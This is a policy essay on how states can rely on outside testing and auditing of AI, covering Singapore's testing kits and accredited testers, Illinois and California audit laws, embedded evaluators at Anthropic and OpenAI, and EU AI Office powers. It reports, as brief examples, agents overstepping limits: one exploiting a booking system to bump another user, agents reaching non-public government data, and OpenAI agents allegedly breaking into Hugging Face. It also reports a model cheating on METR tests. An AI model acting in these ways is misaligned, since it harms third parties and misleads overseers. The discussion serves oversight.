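So the regional tests were the ones still missing in January. A ministry in Jakarta that downloaded the kit then would have got a method and some Western questions, with South-East Asian questions promised for later. The data leakage row also weakens the clinic's A, because IMDA itself warns that generic benchmarks won't cover the particular records an application can reach.

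IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. This makes sense for the company running the test, but a state relying on the result learns little from "passed" unless it knows the threshold. The kit doesn't require anyone to disclose the threshold, and neither do most of the published methods in the twenty-jurisdiction study.

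In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for AI agents. Testers using it track what an agent does throughout a task, not just the outcome, and keep monitoring and retesting the agent after release (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. That agent could have passed a test that checked only whether its user got into the class.

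### Pairing companies with testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest were from Europe, North America, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The applications included a public health assistant, an airport chatbot, an anti-money-laundering tool and a hospital system for summarising medical reports. Sixteen of the 17 were already in use, some with only a limited group of users, so most of the tests took place after release.

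The published findings cover how to test AI applications. Most deployers worried about accuracy first, along with their industry's rules and harmful content. They rarely found standard benchmarks useful, except for checking content produced by public-facing applications, and usually had to create test data for their own application. Both people and models scored the outputs, and the Foundation concluded that model judges are necessary but need checking against human scores.

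A successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and takes applicants continuously. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, which had 17 pairs, because the latest group had 13. Thirty is a small number for more than a year's work, although each test required a lot of tailoring.

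According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the Foundation and IMDA charge nothing for advice and introductions. Testers may charge the deployer, though some seem to have worked for free at first in the hope of later business. In mid-2025 the two bodies were still "working towards" covering part of the testers' fees, with testing in Singapore as one condition.

Deployers choose their tester after "commercial discussions", so a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The two sides publish a case study without the test results, which stay confidential even from IMDA unless one side asks to share them and IMDA agrees. A company can also keep regulators out of the exercise. Nobody certifies the application after testing.

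These terms probably make companies more willing to take part, and they let testers be frank with a bank about results it would not want published. But they make the programme nearly useless as evidence for other governments. A Malaysian health ministry could learn how a hospital in Singapore tested a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot worked well.

### Accrediting the testers

Singapore now accredits testing firms. On 14 October 2026 the Foundation named the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Together, these firms tested nine of the 17 applications in the pilot.

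Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as the starter kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and require it to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of test for which the firm has shown competence. The Foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment applies to the system as it was on the day of the assessment, and that they remain responsible for any remaining risk.

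Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said that many firms may simply run public benchmarks or stock jailbreaks against a client's system, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). He considers that a useful start but not enough. Buyers wanted a certification scheme because they can't always judge testers themselves. A hospital without technical staff, for example, can't easily tell such a firm from a better one, but it can now consult a list of certified firms.

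The list is weaker evidence of independence. The Foundation's parent wrote the guidelines, and the Foundation accredits the firms, introduces them to customers and wants the market to grow. None of this shows that it has approved a weak firm, but a foreign regulator would have more reason to trust the list if an outside body checked the Foundation's accreditation. Even then, the deployer would be choosing its own tester.

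Singapore's national accreditation council runs a separate programme for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that covers how organisations manage AI rather than how their applications perform.

### What free software saves

Britain's institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, a framework in which programmers write and run their own evaluations. Using it takes more skill than picking a cookbook in Moonshot, but it can handle a wider range of tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, but doesn't name the institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect the software to lower costs significantly for new testing firms, though they also argue that Britain should put more money into it.

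How much a poorer state saves by sharing software depends on the other costs of local testing. Split m, the cost of local testing, into s, the cost of writing general software and test sets, and r, the cost of adapting and running them. Ten states working separately spend 10(s + r). If one shares its software and test sets with the rest, together they spend s + 10r, which saves 9s. Suppose, for illustration, that m is £1 million and s is £300,000. The total then falls from £10 million to £7.3 million, a saving of about a quarter, compared with nearly nine-tenths in the earlier example of shared frontier testing.

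The pilot suggests that r is the larger part, because standard test data rarely fitted and people had to be involved at every stage. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said on the AI Verify Foundation's website that "running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part", and that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

Even with Inspect, a state with no budget still needs programmers, speakers of the local languages, and either computing power or paid access to the models. Neither Inspect nor Moonshot provides access to models before their release.

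Free advice can lower the cost of testing somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network finished its first guide to good practice for third-party evaluators in 2026, and that France's institute wrote a companion piece on testing with limited resources. A ministry with three technical staff could follow the French advice, which is to identify first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

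### Use by Singapore's neighbours

Singapore is the only South-East Asian country on the pilot's list of participating places. The Sandbox later brought in KBTG, the technology arm of a Thai banking group. Vulcan, a Singaporean tester, tested KBTG's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written with Roman letters. Thai staff may well type in all four ways, and an English benchmark would miss three of them. But a company using a Singaporean tester is quite different from a Thai regulator relying on Singapore's tests.

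Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that draws on AI Verify and the starter kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If other countries adopt it, a neighbour could require tests that follow the standard without depending on Singapore to run them.

The regional body that might organise this is new. Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) declared on 26 October 2025 that they would set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its planned work includes sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards. ASEAN's secretary-general had hoped it would be formally established by early 2026. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister said that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the region's digital ministers had endorsed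 the declaration (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026).

The leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. No budget figure appears to be public. The announced functions don't commit the network to testing models itself, so for now it looks more like a place to exchange methods than a shared laboratory.

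### Safe applications on dangerous models

Even a good test of an application reveals little about the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, that every system built on it inherits them, and that they "are not visible from any single application". The clinic's chatbot might keep every patient's information private while someone else uses the same model to help break into the clinic's network, a risk that is not among the five in the starter kit.

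The programme's defenders accept part of this. The AI Verify Foundation calls work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, because an application must meet the standards of a particular hospital or bank, and each database or process connected to the model can fail in its own way. Singapore's AI Safety Institute likewise warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may fail once a company builds it into a product. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, adds a political reason. He thinks states without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining American companies, so they can achieve more by governing how people use the models.

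On this view, most of the harm that a small state faces from AI arises when applications are used, and its government has power over that use. The claim about power seems right, because Singapore can tell its own hospitals what to deploy. The claim about harm is plausible for everyday cases, such as wrong medical advice or, in another of Ng's examples, the Meta agent that gave a seller's home address to a buyer. But the pilot didn't count harms, and even a count of incidents would give little weight to a rare attack that shut down a power grid.

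The defence doesn't apply to Ng's remaining example, in which an experimental OpenAI agent reached non-public information in an Australian government system. No application test by the Australians could have prevented that, because the agent wasn't theirs. Singapore seems aware of this gap. On the day it named the accredited testers, it also announced a taskforce to protect its telecoms and media companies against cyberattacks that use frontier AI. The members will share intelligence on new attack techniques and publish guidelines by mid-2027.

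Poorer states would struggle to copy even Singapore's application testing. Singapore has banks and hospitals that can pay for testing, a government that can waive accreditation fees, and enough local demand to keep several specialist firms in business. A country with none of these could still download the kits and send a few staff to learn how to use them. For anything more, it would probably have to hire one of Singapore's testers and pay whatever the tester charged.

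## Private auditors of frontier developers under American state laws

Singapore's accredited firms test what a bank or hospital has built on top of a model. Auditing the model's developer requires access to its records and staff, and no American state required developers to admit auditors until 2026. Illinois passed the first such law in July. California followed in September with rules for the auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Foreign ministries have no say in who these auditors are, so what the ministries learn depends mostly on what the auditors are allowed to publish.

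### A plan for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the models' internals, learn how the company trained them and how it allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Some secrets would stay on site, where only part of the audit team could read them under a non-disclosure agreement. The paper suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which seems a weak point if the developer's own model wrote it.

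Auditors would examine the whole company because a model can do harm before its release. Someone might steal it, or it might go wrong while the company's own engineers are using it. A ministry would learn nothing about either danger from even an excellent test report on a released chatbot. The audits would also cover deliberate misuse and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

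| Level | What the auditor could vouch for | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More of the company's overall risks, with greater access to unpublished information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
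| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

These levels would be useful to a state that relies on audits, because a developer could call its model "audited" at any of them. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and nobody can yet do an audit at that level. So for now, every audit report depends on the unstated assumption that the company was honest about whatever the auditor couldn't check.

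Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, which can happen within days or weeks of the audit. Auditors would return after major releases and serious incidents, with automatic monitoring in between. This would deal with outdated results better than an annual certificate, but a foreign ministry would benefit only if someone told it that a finding had lapsed.

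To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. People would also have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Everyone else, presumably including most foreign governments, might get a summary or a redacted version.

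The paper lists the need for more audit providers as one of the most urgent problems. Several of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the groups that developers now ask for evaluations. These co-authors know the work first-hand, but they also stand to benefit from more demand for it.

### Illinois orders the audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, became law in early July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The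 requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the expense of an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that gave away a very capable model and earned $400 million from other products would be exempt.

The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the topics the framework must cover, which include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. Because the developer writes the framework, a company could do well in a compliance audit by promising little and doing what it promised. A foreign health ministry would learn from a clean audit that the company had followed its framework, but would still have to read the framework to judge whether it was good enough.

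The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. A company that cared about its reputation would probably comply anyway.

The act sets rules for publishing audit results, so foreign governments should be able to read some results starting in 2028. But developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The emergency agency also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Governments such as Kenya's or Finland's would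 depend on someone in Illinois to pass on a warning.

### California regulates the auditors

California has taken almost the opposite approach, with two laws about auditors but no requirement to hire one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the first. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and set up procedures for suspending them. This is close to accreditation, but the law states that nobody has to use such an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

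The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, a firm only has to supply its contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds and its standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The registry must carry a prominent statement that California doesn't endorse the firms on it, so a ministry can't rely on registration as a mark of quality.

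The independence rules in AB 1405 are more demanding. An auditor may not examine systems it helped to design, or have a financial interest in the company that would impair its judgment (a reasonable fee doesn't count). It may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for the same work at the company within the past 12 months. But the legislature weakened one rule. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, while the final version forbids them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

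The law requires each report to describe its own limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. States relying on the audit should want this information. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years. But the report goes to the audited company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. Designated organisations send yearly reports to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but these needn't include results for particular models.

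Under SB 813, the agency should also accept, where practicable, audits made to meet similar requirements elsewhere, so a company might use its Illinois audit in California. The clause isn't limited to American requirements, and an audit done for a foreign regulator might count too, although this would help California rely on other governments and not the other way around.

| Instrument | Who may audit | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | What outsiders can read |
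|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party hired by the developer | LegiScan's summary mentions no such body | Presumably the developer | Audit results, under the act's publication rules |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state designates | The Government Operations Agency | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the result | The criteria; no duty to publish an audit |
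| California AB 1405 | Any registered auditor | Nobody; registering is not an endorsement | The assessed company may pay a reasonable fee | The registry; the report goes to the company |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Neither California law gives a foreign government the right to read a report or question an auditor. A government can still rely on whatever it obtains, but if a report turned out to be wrong, neither law would require anyone to tell that government.

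### The White House accord and the evaluators inside the companies

In late September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody has settled how such evaluators should be funded, what access they will have or whom they will report to. The Paris Declaration supports independent evaluation in similarly loose terms.

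The companies had already promised more than this. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match the pledge. An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can demand narrow redactions,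 which METR can publicly question.

OpenAI announced its first phase a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes further terms and argues that they fall well short of what Altman pledged.

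| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on access or publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Evaluations and adversarial testing, among other things | At an early stage, with less access than METR | Reuters |
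| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | May not use what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it | thezvi |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) | Narrower than METR had proposed | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No public results on models used only internally | thezvi |
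| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | thezvi |

None of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. That seems right, and such a check would also come closest to what Illinois will require in 2028. METR had asked to study OpenAI's internal incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator confined to one training run would struggle to check this allegation.

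Access to staff is another problem. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a hidden fault might well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

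In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report that foreign governments can read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, since a safety report that sped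 up the race would partly defeat its purpose.

The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't judge the missing evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a ministry's own experts might have interpreted it differently. Because those experts can't see it, the ministry has to decide how much to trust METR.

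### One model and three scores

Even a published number can mislead. In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using a measure called the time horizon. Testers give a model tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The horizon is shorter if testers count cheats as failures, because the model then succeeds less often, and longer if they count them as successes. Discarding those attempts generally gives a figure in between.

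In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is almost seven weeks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A labour ministry given the 11.3-hour figure might conclude that the model can't yet take over a month-long project, while one given the 270-hour figure for the same model on the same test might begin planning for mass redundancies.

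A ministry given only one of the numbers would also miss the most useful finding, which is that the model cheated often enough to change the result this much. For an office considering letting the model handle benefit claims, the cheating matters more than how long a task the model can complete. Its staff would want to know what the cheating looked like, and whether the model would also take shortcuts with real claims that nobody was checking. They might learn this from transcripts, but they couldn't learn it from a time horizon.

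METR published all three figures, so it would be unfair to call this a failure on its part. The danger is that a developer, a newspaper or a partner government will pass on only one of them. A state that relies on these scores could protect itself by refusing to use any score that comes without its scoring rule.

### Who pays and who opens the door

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

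Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Losing one client wouldn't ruin a firm as large as Accenture, but the people who run the joint business would still have a reason to dislike a harsh report. Faculty's staff may well resist pressure to soften it, but a reader abroad has no way to confirm that they did.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign, but anyone relying on Goodfire's findings should know that OpenAI, its host, has been a possible buyer.

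A non-profit auditor funded by donations doesn't need the developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to get access. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. Both companies also choose their evaluators. METR could in principle publish a harshly critical report about either company and survive financially, but the company might not invite it back. Shipowners have similar power over private ship inspectors.

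Developers also control how long a test lasts, and the private testers complain that they get too little time. If a tester finds a way round the safeguards, the finding stands however short the test was. But a certificate that reports no serious problems is much weaker evidence after a short test, and this is the result developers are keenest to show to foreign buyers. The tester's report should therefore state how many days the tester had.

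Companies that use the same contractor also risk sharing its mistakes. In 2026, Meta and Google each traced an incident to tests run with the same firm, Irregular. Two cases are too few to judge the firm's general quality, but they show how seemingly independent customers can have a common weak point.

Suppose any one contractor has a 10% chance of missing a certain dangerous ability in an AI model. If two developers use different contractors whose errors are unrelated, the chance that both tests miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both use the same contractor with the same flawed method, the chance can be as high as 10%. In either case, a ministry comparing the two reports would see them agree and could easily take the agreement for confirmation. Contractors often learn from the same papers and use the same software, so the chance for two separate firms is probably between 1% and 10%.

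METR raises a milder form of the same issue because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff can compare the two companies in a way hardly anyone else can, which is valuable. But if its methods miss something, that could affect what the public knows about both.

### The proposed remedies and what is wrong with them

*Pooled funding.* Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent board would hire the auditors, so no auditor would lose income by angering a particular company. A levy of 0.1% on a developer earning $20 billion a year would raise $20 million, enough for almost sixty technical staff at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. Choosing the board would be harder than raising the money, because the companies would expect seats in return for their payments. The fund would also still shrink if the industry withdrew its support. Brundage and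 colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

If a regulator chose the auditor and the company still paid, the company could no longer shop for a lenient one. The regulator would need to know the field well enough to choose, and few governments do. It could also have motives of its own, as the ban on publishing CAISI's assessments suggests, and could choose an auditor who was unlikely to speak out. Foreign states would depend on another country's officials instead of on a company, though those officials at least have to answer to their own voters and courts.

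If a developer had to change auditors every few years, each new team would have less reason to protect old friendships and might notice what its predecessor overlooked. This works in trades with many competent firms. But only a handful of groups can audit frontier developers, so the same few would circulate among the same few companies, and each change would lose knowledge that took months to build. Rotating individual team members would keep some of that knowledge and seems a better fit until there are more auditors.

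*Liability.* Auditors would presumably take more care if they had to pay for harm caused by careless reports. But a small non-profit could not survive such a claim, and might refuse the work or add so many reservations to its reports that nobody could use them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practice. A foreign ministry would gain little from auditor liability in any case, because it has no contract with the auditor and would have to persuade an American court that the auditor owed it a legal duty.

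Liability rules can also weaken auditing, as the history of SB 813 shows. One early version would have let a developer defend itself against a claim for damages by showing that an approved organisation had certified its model. A later version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Either rule would have made a certificate worth a great deal of money and given companies a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, which is probably safer.

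*Audits of auditors.* Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit overseer modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards. Foreign readers would benefit more from this than from the other remedies, since they could rely on one body's published judgments instead of investigating every firm. But the overseer would need specialists from the same small pool, and to check a report properly it would have to see secrets that the developer had wanted few people to see.

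Oversight also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the registry. If fifty auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. PwC could afford that, but a six-person non-profit might not be able to, and in that case the fees would drive out some of the auditors California most needs.

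A relying state can't impose any of these remedies on an American company by itself. But it can adopt another proposal from *Frontier AI Auditing* and make audits a condition of public purchasing. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model for its hospitals unless the developer handed over the latest audit report, including the section on limitations that California will require. It could also ask who paid the auditor, how long the audit took, which version of the model it covered and what the company had redacted. A large developer might decide that one small country's order isn't worth the trouble, but it would find the same request from ten ministries harder to ignore.

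## The European Union's single evaluator for 27 states

A developer can refuse to give ministries an audit report, even if ten of them ask for it. The 27 members of the European Union have given one body, the AI Office, the legal power to require one. The office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models for the whole Union under the AI Act of 2024. Malta and Latvia therefore rely on the same evaluator as Germany.

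The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as harm to public security or the economy. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a model qualifies if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it. All frontier models almost certainly qualify.

Only the European Commission may enforce the AI Act's rules on models, while member states supervise most of the applications that companies build on those models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

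| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An application from the same company as its model | AI Office |
| An application built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Any other application | National authorities |
| AI used by the Union's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If a Maltese hospital buys a chatbot that OpenAI built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If a Maltese company built the chatbot on the same model instead, the Maltese authorities supervise the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model.

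A single supervisor avoids a problem the Union has had with its data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that critics have accused some of these authorities of being understaffed and applying the law inconsistently. Bogucki, an expert quoted by Euronews (2025), feared the same for the parts of the AI Act that national authorities enforce, because governments differ in how much they want to enforce them.

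The drawback is that members have no second evaluator if the AI Office misses a danger. Neither a small state like Malta nor a large one like Germany can order its own evaluation under the Act. Political pressure on the Commission would also affect all 27 states at once. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that large antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump.

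### From a developer's own tests to a ban

The Act lets the Commission increase the pressure on a developer in stages.

1. *The developer tests its own model.* Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.
2. *The Commission asks for information.* Under Article 91 it can demand technical documents, test reports and other evidence that the developer is complying.
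3. *The AI Office tests the model.* Article 92 allows this if the information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has one representative.
4. *The Commission requires changes.* Under Article 93 it can tell the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
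5. *The Commission imposes a fine.* Article 101 sets the limit at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Illinois audit law allows at most $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act as adopted in 2024 also applies the 3% limit to developers that refuse to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower limit for them, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Under the lower limit, a developer with a dangerous model might find it cheaper to refuse a test than to fail one.

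The AI Office would rather not go through all these stages. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice". If a developer offers during these discussions to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action.

### What the evaluators may see

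The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code, access to the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. By contrast, even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic can't see the architecture of the company's models.

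The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. With such logs, a developer could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This power should reassure a small state worried about a slow investigation, although nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would use it.

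The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel, so the developer can't pick a lenient evaluator. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, shared staff and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

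A recent contract with a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is now working on a project inside OpenAI. The Commission could avoid using him to evaluate an OpenAI model. But if it turned away everyone who had recently worked for a developer, it would lose many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

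### How a small state can set off an evaluation

Under Article 88, a national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this to do its own work. The Commission can refuse, and member states can't order the AI Office to test a model.

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts has more influence. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, and the Office can respond by starting an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires a majority of members to support an alert, or 31 if all the seats are filled. If a third of members, or 20, agree, the member leading a piece of work can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

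Each member state should have between one and three nationals on the panel, if enough qualified people apply. The European Commission lists one member from Malta, one from Latvia and three from Germany. This is a generous share for Malta, but the experts don't represent their governments. So if the Maltese government is worried about a model, it needs evidence that will convince experts from other countries.

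A Maltese company may have an easier route, because companies that build applications on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they think the model's developer has broken the Act. A developer's employees can also report violations confidentially.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers should have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

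Under the Code, developers don't need external evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and can't find any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

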